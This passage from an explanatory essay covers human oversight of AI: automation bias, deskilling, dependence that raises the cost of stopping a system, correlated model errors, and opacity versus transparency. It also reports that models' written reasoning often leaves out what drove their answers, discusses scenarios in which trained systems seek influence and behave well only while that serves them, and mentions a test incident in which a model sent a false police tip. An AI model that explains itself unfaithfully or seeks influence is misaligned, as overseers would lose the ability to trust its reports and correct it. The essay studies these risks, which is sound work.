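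The case does not show how often such incidents happen, since calculating an error rate requires the total number of runs. It also comes from testing, where companies expect to find faults. A defender of current practice could add that disclosure worked, though slowly. Anthropic found the cases, notified the agencies and published them.

### Supervisors get worse at supervising

If the payments company's reviewers pick cases at random, each will come across a wrong decision about once every three months. The rest of the time, they will be agreeing with the software. People do this kind of work badly, for reasons that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out when computers were taking over control of chemical plants and similar operations. The paper cites studies going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a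 display on which little happened. A classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them log the readings, but people can write down a number without noticing what it is.

Automation erodes operators' skill as well as their attention. Operators who control a process by hand make a few well-timed adjustments, but they lose that timing when a computer takes over. They also stop building up a picture of the plant's condition through the shift. When the automatic system fails, something is already wrong with the process, so an operator who is out of practice has to do a job that needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

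She also pointed out a contradiction in the operator's role as supervisor. Managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge those decisions. When the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator has "an impossible task".

A related failing, which psychologists call automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, a smaller drop but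 still a large one.

Training in using AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered checking a language model's output. The doctors could consult a model's advice on six written cases. The advice was correct for one group, while for the other the researchers planted errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Both experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. This makes the effect easier to detect but probably understates the problem in practice, because people who often encounter errors have more reason to stay alert.

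Legislators have nevertheless relied heavily on human supervisors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies shield agencies that adopt faulty algorithms, because the official who signs off on a result can be blamed for it. He would require an agency to show evidence that its staff can supervise a particular algorithm before the agency uses it.

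Green also reports a case in which human supervision worked better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a technical fault made some scores wrong for a time, the workers overrode many of the wrong ones. They had their own information about each family. So supervision can work when the supervisor has separate evidence and time to consider it, but the reviewer with three minutes and a screen filled in by the software has neither.

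Managers can also measure whether supervision is working. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and gives an estimate of how many threats they miss. The payments company could add known errors to its reviewers' queue in the same way. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators stop trusting the system, but some distrust is useful when their job is to check it.

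Evidence that AI erodes professional skill is newer and thinner than evidence that it erodes attention. The most discussed study is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and doctors used it for only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

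A fall of a fifth within months among experienced doctors would be alarming if AI caused it. The study cannot establish that, because it did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things may have changed over the winter. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including AI-assisted ones, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors had lost a skill or had temporarily got used to waiting for a highlight on the screen.

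Even if the loss of skill is real, it may be worth accepting. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, and patients care about the combined performance of doctor and machine. Airliners have likewise become safer while pilots do less of the flying. But to stay in control, people need their own skill when the machine is wrong or unavailable. Airlines rely on automation but also pay for regular simulator sessions so that pilots can still fly by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Firms that bought software to save on staff will be slow to pay for such training.

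### Dependence raises the cost of stopping

By the time it disclosed the police tip, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do so easily because nobody outside the company relied on them. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers is in a different position, and simple arithmetic shows how this affects its managers' judgement when they suspect a fault. Stopping the software makes sense if

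p × H > S

where p is the probability that the fault is real, H is the harm it will do if they let it run, and S is the cost of stopping. Suppose H is £5 million. While the bank still has officers who can take over, a day without the software costs £50,000, so managers should stop it if they think there is more than a 1% chance of a real fault. Once the officers have gone, a day without lending costs £1 million, and the same reasoning tells them to wait until the chance exceeds 20%. The off-switch is as good as it ever was, but the managers now need far more evidence before they use it, and gathering evidence takes time during which the fault may be doing harm.

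Dependence on one supplier caused widespread disruption on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but each affected computer needed a separate repair, often by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The outage was unplanned and came from an ordinary programming error with a known fix, but it gives an idea of what a deliberate shutdown would involve for a firm with no other way to work.

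Firms have two good remedies. They can often go back to an earlier version of a system instead of switching it off, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic chatbot in 2025. This works only if the earlier version lacks the fault and is still compatible with the firm's other software. Firms can also keep a reserve, as hospitals do with generators they rarely run. A bank could keep a few loan officers in practice by having them decide a share of loans themselves. In Bainbridge's terms, this would give them some hands-on control in every shift. Both remedies cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, but the reserve looks like waste in years when nothing goes wrong.

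Bainbridge thought that a process that can fail within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, needed a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

### Shared models make errors coincide

If 100 lenders each run a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, an average of one lender a year will have a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in ten million. If all 100 lenders instead rent the same model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all of them will have the fault at once. An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another, but that will not help if they all use the same faulty model.

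Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both erred, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

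Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The number of shared mistakes may still fall as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes in total. But a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that a second model would not catch.

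Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms choosing independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent choices.

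The later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, seem to make models more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models before and after those stages, asking each to choose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. After the later training, the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Models also became 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. Human employers discriminate too, but research on American firms has found that they differ widely in how much. A bias that most models share would leave older applicants with fewer employers likely to consider them.

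Some of this agreement is justified. Bone and colleagues think the models agree more after training mainly because they have become better at judging skills and qualifications, and twenty competent recruiters would also turn down many of the same people. Agreement can even benefit applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite an economic model in which those who get offers have more to choose between, while firms fill about as many posts as before. A shared model also has advantages for control, because many people look for its faults and one repair reaches every user.

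Some of the measurements also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Since all three models faced the same outcomes, any surprising event pushed their errors in the same direction, and cautious human forecasters working independently would also show a high correlation. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the models tended to choose the same wrong answer when several were available.

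Shared errors also make AI less reliable at reviewing other AI. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to grade the others, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI grader and found that both kinds tended to err on the same items. The cause was unclear, though disagreement among the human graders who set the standard could be part of it. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95 of the payments company's 100 daily errors when its mistakes are independent of the payment software's. If it instead shares the software's blind spots and misses 60, the company spends less on reviewers but wrongly believes that most errors are being caught.

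### Competition rewards delegation

A firm worried about this could delegate less, but whether it can afford to depends on how much its errors cost it. If a reviewer at the payments company costs £160 a day, or £1 for each decision checked, full review costs £1 million a day. It catches at most 100 errors, which works out at £10,000 per error. If the average error costs the company £500 in refunds and lost custom, it will not pay for full review, and a competitor that did would have to charge more. Targeted review costs £10,000 a day and catches up to 60 errors, at about £167 each, so it pays for itself. Competition tends to reduce checking to the amount that protects the firm, which may be too little to protect everyone else.

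The AI researcher Paul Christiano followed this pressure much further in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals people can measure, but most of what people want is hard to measure. A bank that trains its systems to raise customer-satisfaction scores may find that they do so by keeping customers from noticing fees. If managers then add a count of complaints, the systems find ways to discourage customers from complaining. Such fixes work at first because people can still see for themselves whether customers are better off. As firms and governments hand over more work to AI, the reports people use to judge results increasingly come from systems that are also trained on measurable targets. Those who opt out fall behind by every visible measure. Eventually, society pursues goals that nobody quite chose, and people no longer understand what is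 wrong well enough to change course.

Christiano added a more violent possibility, in which training may produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as that serves them. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster pushes a few automated systems out of familiar conditions. Their failures disrupt other systems and spread faster than people can respond. Unlike the first scenario, this one assumes that models acquire aims of their own.

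People distorted measures long before AI. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The episode supports Christiano's account of what happens to targets. It also shows how such a process can end, since customers noticed the accounts, a newspaper investigated, and regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016. Christiano, however, is describing a world nobody has yet seen, in which customers, reporters and regulators all rely on the same sort of system.

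*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on bad measures. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore press their interests by quitting, striking or refusing to obey, as well as by voting. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to replace people with it, and each replacement removes a little of this leverage. The effects reinforce each other, because firms that rely on AI have money to shape laws and public opinion, and a government that lives on taxes from such firms has less reason to please its citizens. Eventually people may have neither the influence to reverse the process nor any way to live outside it, even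 if every step is legal and every AI system does what its owner asks.

Some researchers compare a state that no longer needs its people's work with states that live on oil revenue, which often neglect their citizens. Norway is an exception, with great oil wealth and a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. The main question is whether people's legal rights survive once the people are no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work and keep a good deal of political power, but they live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves. The premise that AI will replace workers is also mostly a forecast. In surveys up to early 2026, most firms with AI used it to help staff, not to replace them.

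The law can change what competition rewards by making firms pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. If each error cost the payments company £10,000 in damages, even full review would begin to pay for itself. Liability works less well where the victim cannot tell that anything went wrong. The traveller had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, whereas a man refused a loan by a faulty model has only a letter of refusal, which doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake. Liability hardly works at all against the slow loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no single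 firm identifiably harms anyone.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the premises lead to a loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human direction. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the adoption of those products by firms, which must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, which leaves time to notice problems and respond.

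Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control requires a person to understand or approve each decision. Engineers already use access permissions, circuit breakers, audits and other safeguards to limit machines, and these work even on systems faster or stronger than people. AI that a firm cannot control will be too unreliable to be profitable. They expect much human work to become specifying, monitoring and controlling AI, just as many factory jobs became minding machines.

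This is a strong reply to versions of the argument in which control fails soon and everywhere. Surveys partly support it, since the number of firms that use AI has risen fast but most still use it lightly. The evidence on delegation within those firms is too poor to settle the question. The reply is weakest on supervision. Bainbridge thought people could not do monitoring jobs well, so having more people in those jobs is reassuring only if employers design them so that people can. Slow adoption also does not prevent dependence, because a firm that loses its manual skills over 20 years still ends up without them and may be less likely to notice the loss.

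The history of steam power shows how a society can get a dangerous technology under control, and how long that may take. As Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), boilers on American steamboats had been exploding since the 1810s. Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, which had little effect, and a stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers under pressure and to license engineers. Deaths then fell. Owners had opposed regulation and competed on speed for most of that time, but competition did not prevent control in the end.

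Legislators dealing with boilers had two advantages that they cannot count on with AI. When a boiler exploded, everyone on the river knew that something had failed, whereas the false tip in Philadelphia sat in a spam folder for 81 days. Inspectors could also fill a boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which gave them reliable evidence of whether it would hold.

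## Opacity, and transparency as understanding of a model's mechanism

When boilers began exploding on American steamboats, nobody was sure why. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down and released explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory and others, found no hydrogen, and pointed to more ordinary causes such as weak plates and too little water. The boilers worked the same way as before, but they were now less opaque to engineers, who knew more of the facts that explained their behaviour.

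The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, treats opacity as a relation between a process, a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know every element that matters for judging its result. Which elements matter can vary, since a student may need to see a proof step that her professor considers too trivial to write down. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the elements that matter. He had in mind computer simulations, in which no human could examine every calculation between the theory and the output.

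Calling a system a black box therefore means little without saying to whom it is opaque. A bank's scoring formula may be opaque to applicants but clear to the engineer who maintains it. If she retires without documenting it, the formula becomes opaque to the bank as well. Humphreys's definition also sets a high bar for transparency. Hardly any driver knows everything relevant about her own brakes, so by this definition they are opaque to her. Opacity of this sort is normal, and it threatens control only when people lack a fact they need to foresee, correct or stop what a system does.

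Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disputes the view that opacity depends on the person, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because training people better might cure opacity that came only from a lack of skill. Even if Alvarado is right, it still matters who needs to understand a system and for what purpose.

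### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and form of learned models.

Companies may keep a formula secret to protect it from competitors or from the people it scores. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This changes their score but not their ability to repay. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. An applicant who cannot read code will learn nothing from the bank's source code unless he hires somebody who can.

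The remaining source of opacity is the mismatch between a model's parameters, which training fits to reduce error, and the concepts people reason with. This mismatch is slight in a model with a dozen parameters and severe in one with billions.

Only this last kind of opacity remains after full disclosure. Suppose the bank publishes everything it has and gives a refused applicant the help of the best engineers in the field for a year, so that neither secrecy nor lack of expertise is an obstacle. The engineers could explain the refusal within minutes if the bank used a short formula, but if it used a large neural network, they could still have only a partial explanation at the end of the year.

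Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle, and conclude that almost all models trained on large datasets are both. Their case for opacity in practice is strong, because the models are too large to examine in full and developers may replace one within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing it. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker. One reason they give is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, but this makes a system opaque only until somebody works the mathematics out, as the Franklin Institute did with boilers.

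### Scoring one applicant by hand

Transparency is the opposite of opacity. Lipton describes it as "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works" and divides it into three levels. Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand what the training procedure will produce.

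A small lending model has all three. Suppose a bank has trained one on old loans, with three facts about each borrower, and the parameters have settled at these values:

z = −3.5 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.04 × (repayments as a % of income) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

The man who wants £12,000 for a van has missed one payment, would spend 15% of his income on repayments, and has been in his job for five years. His score and his estimated probability of default are

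z = −3.5 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 − 0.1 × 5 = −2.6

p = 1 / (1 + e²·⁶) ≈ 0.07

If the bank lends whenever the estimate is below 10%, the applicant gets the loan. A loan officer can calculate the estimate by hand on a calculator in under a minute, so the model is simulatable. She can also see what would have changed the decision. The bank would have refused him if he had missed two payments, which would have raised his estimate to 14%, or if repayments had taken 26% of his income.

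Each parameter also has a meaning. One more missed payment adds 0.8 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2 for every applicant. But a parameter's meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In an example from Lipton, vaccination appears to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people in these groups are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. Similarly, years in a job may partly stand in for the borrower's age. If the bank added age to the model and retrained it, the −0.1 for years in a job might shrink to almost nothing. The parameter describes how this model treats years in a job, given its other inputs, and does not show that staying in a job makes people repay.

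As for algorithmic transparency, training a model of this form provably leads to a single best set of parameters, provided that no input duplicates the others and that the inputs do not perfectly separate defaulters from everyone else. Training from different starting values therefore produces the same model. Lenders use models like this. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, built its models with the same kind of formula and gave interpretability as a reason.

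### A large tree, a language model and a loan officer

People often describe decision trees as transparent models. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan applicant has missed more than one payment, in which each answer leads to another question until the last one leads to a decision. A tree with 12 rounds of questions can have 4,095 questions and 4,096 possible endings. Each applicant goes through only 12 of those questions, so a loan officer can follow one applicant's route in a minute or two. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a question would take the officer more than 11 hours, and she would have forgotten most of it by the end.

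Whether this tree is simulatable depends on whether the test is the size of the model or the work needed for a single output. Lipton allows both versions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one route is not enough to make a model transparent, because in some programs the only route a person can follow might be the one that goes straight to an error message. The loan officer who has traced one refusal knows why the tree refused that applicant, but not how it treats applicants in general.

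The tree is more transparent on the other levels. Each question is in plain words, although its effect depends on the answers that led to it. The usual training procedure is also easy to understand. It picks the question that best separates defaulters from the rest, splits the records by their answers, and repeats this within each group. But this procedure does not guarantee the best possible tree, and a small change in the records can produce a very different one.

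A language model with 70 billion parameters, all of them published, needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token, or 140 billion in total. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years for a single token. The input is readable text, but a typical parameter has no meaning that anyone can state. Researchers have worked out what some of the larger structures inside such models do. Engineers wrote the training procedure and can often forecast how far the average error will fall with more training, but they cannot derive from the procedure what the finished model will do with an unusual loan application. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem, and this is still true.

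The loan officer is no more transparent. Nobody can step through the activity of her brain, say what each part of it contributes to a refusal, or predict what 20 years in the job will teach her. Lipton observes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Introspection also helps less than people suppose. An essay at Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people can follow the inputs and outputs of many of their own brain processes, but not what happens in between.

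| System | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature linear model | Yes | Yes, if read with the other inputs in mind | Yes |
| Tree with 4,095 questions | For one applicant, but not for the whole tree | Yes | In part |
| Language model with published parameters | No | For a few parts only | No |
| Human expert | No | No | No |

A model's type alone does not determine its place in this table. A linear model with 50,000 inputs would not be simulatable, and one whose inputs were obscure mathematical combinations of the original data would not be decomposable. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

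The loan officer's failure on every count shows that organisations can work with decision-makers they don't understand, but an opaque model is not necessarily as acceptable. Banks have had centuries to learn how lending staff typically go wrong, and one officer's bad habits affect only the applicants she sees.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Lipton's levels apply to a model and the way it learned. But a bank runs its model inside a larger program, on particular computers and with particular data, and the bank may misunderstand any of these. Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

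The bank could have one of these without the others. Everyone there may know the algorithm, a three-feature formula, without realising that the code divides monthly repayments by yearly income. The program would then estimate the van buyer's risk of default at 4% instead of 7%. If the code is right but the connection to the credit agency fails one afternoon, the program might record no missed payments and arrive at 3%. Nobody could find this second fault by reading the formula or the code. Knight Capital lacked run transparency in 2011, when one of its trading desks unknowingly used test data to price shares.

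Creel's examples come from science. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping single bits, which would be hard to detect from the algorithm or the code. Climate models can lack functional transparency even though people wrote them. Over the years, scientists have joined many smaller models of oceans, clouds and ice, and have added patches that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. The combined model may no longer follow the algorithm its makers had in mind.

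Neural networks lack functional transparency for a different reason. Even an engineer who traces every response through a small network will not know why it classified an image correctly, or how much each part contributed. In Creel's terms, she knows the learning algorithm but does not understand the algorithm the network learned.

*Contextual Trust* (Kearns 2022) suggests materials that might provide each form of transparency for an AI model: an outline of the algorithm or a paper on its training, the source code with its documentation, and logs of individual runs. A person can have all of these useful materials and still understand very little. Creel insists that structural transparency requires being able to read the code and also understanding how it brings about the result.

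### Understanding that supports predictions

Lipton's "some sense of understanding" leaves room for people to think they understand a model when they don't. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter definition, in which an AI system is transparent if people understand the mechanisms behind its behaviour in detail and can use that understanding to predict what it will do.

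The three-feature model easily meets this requirement. Anyone with the formula can tell, before the bank receives any applications, that an extra year in the same job will never raise an applicant's estimated risk. A loan officer can predict the large tree's verdict on any particular applicant, but she could not say offhand whether the tree ever refuses someone for earning more. A short program could check this by going through all 4,096 endings, because the tree's rules are explicit. The language model has no comparable list of rules.

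Prediction without understanding does not meet the definition. A clerk who has watched 10,000 of the bank's decisions may guess the next one correctly 95% of the time yet know nothing about the formula. When the bank starts lending to people unlike its past applicants, her guesses will become less reliable without warning. Developers are often in a similar position. Evans and colleagues point out that developers always know how they trained a system and how it has behaved in the situations they have tried. Understanding the mechanism would give them further evidence, which might reveal untried situations in which the system would go wrong.

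### Disclosure and the duty to explain

In politics and business, transparency usually means disclosure. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. An AI company could publish its model's parameters, training code, data and test results, all accurate and complete. Outsiders could then check the company's claims and look for faults it had missed. But they would not find an explanation of how the model turns a loan application into a decision, because the company has no such explanation.

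Conversely, a bank may fully understand its three-feature model but tell the public nothing about it. The model is then opaque to applicants, but the bank could fix this immediately by disclosing how it works.

Some laws require a different kind of transparency, in which firms explain automated decisions to the people affected. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, entitles people to information about such decisions, and many writers call this a "right to explanation". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that firms might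 meet this requirement by telling customers how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A firm can provide that information without understanding its model. The bank only has to change an entry in the application, run the model again and report that the applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment fewer. This helps him because he can dispute the record of the missed payment or wait until it expires. But he learns only what the model outputs in two cases, not how it calculates those outputs. Lipton thought explanations under such laws would have to make claims that people could test and challenge, and considered it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

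### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a person or program produces afterwards. LIME, a popular tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the opaque model's output for each. It then fits a small linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula has the same form as the three-feature model, with a number for each fact about the applicant.

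Suppose an opaque lending model counts missed payments only when repayments take more than 30% of an applicant's income. It refuses a man whose repayments would take 15%, because he has just changed jobs. Missed payments make no difference among the altered copies of his application, so LIME gives them a weight of about zero. That weight is correct for applicants like him. But anyone who took the formula as a description of the whole model would wrongly conclude that missed payments never matter, when the model counts them for every applicant above 30%.

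Other methods have similar limits. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive, but Lipton notes that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. He also describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to explain them by imitating human players' comments. The explanations could sound natural without describing how the first model chose. Lipton worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, end up with misleading ones. He points out that people also give misleading explanations. Universities, for example, have credited admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

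### A model's account of its own reasons

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their own outputs at almost no cost. Evans and colleagues distinguish a rationalising explanation, which gives good grounds for a conclusion, from a process explanation, which describes how the system reached it. For example, "He can afford the repayments" is a good reason to approve a van loan whether or not it influenced the model. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

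*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanation of its own prediction is unlikely to be real introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, which is another reason to expect unfaithful explanations.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model takes it as input. But it is not a record of the calculations inside the network, so it can leave out an influence that mattered. To test for this, researchers put a hint about the answer into a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which the rate of mention was as low as 25% for some types of hint.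 *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for factors that shifted a model's decisions but that its written reasoning rarely mentioned, and found some in hiring.

Researchers cannot compare a model's explanation directly with a mechanism nobody knows, so they measure faithfulness by indirect signs, and the result depends on the method. When *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated methods to judge the same written reasoning, one classed 69.7% of it as faithful and the other 82.6%.

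Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of cases, across seven datasets. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

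gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors answered wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although someone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

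The study also gives some reason not to dismiss these explanations. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, and they helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. It is less clear whether explanations will improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own answer, and found that the faithfulness of these edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found an upward trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones.

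Tests on smaller models show that a model's explanation can misdescribe even its input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had open models choose between short profiles and state what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact described as missing. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one version of the test, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but two other versions did not confirm the result. A bank using such a model might tell an applicant it had refused him for lack of proof of income when the proof was in his file. Or he might supply a document that really was missing and find that it made no difference.

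An explanation that passed Mayne and colleagues' test would still meet only half of the definition in *Truthful AI*. The test measures whether people, or other models, can predict a model's behaviour better after reading the model's explanation. An explanation could improve their predictions by summarising the model's habits, much as the clerk could by describing what she had seen in 10,000 decisions, without containing anything true about the calculations that produced the behaviour.

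## How much of a large model's mechanism is understood

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's internals to work out the steps by which it computes its outputs. They have an advantage over brain scientists because they can record every number in a network, change any of them and run the same input again. Even so, they have explained only a small part of what large models do. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which announced two papers in March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand how models do most of what they do.

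### Why reading the parameters does not help

The layers of a neural network consist of units, or neurons, each of which outputs a single number called its activation. Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, so a bank's engineers can't count on finding one unit for missed payments and following its connections to the refusal. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network uses, although researchers have not settled on an exact definition.

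Two units are enough to illustrate superposition. Their activations are two numbers, which mark a point on a flat sheet, and a feature can be a direction on that sheet. Only two features can have directions at right angles to each other, but five can fit if they spread out like the points of a star, 72° apart. Suppose a small network that processes loan applications has arranged five features like this:

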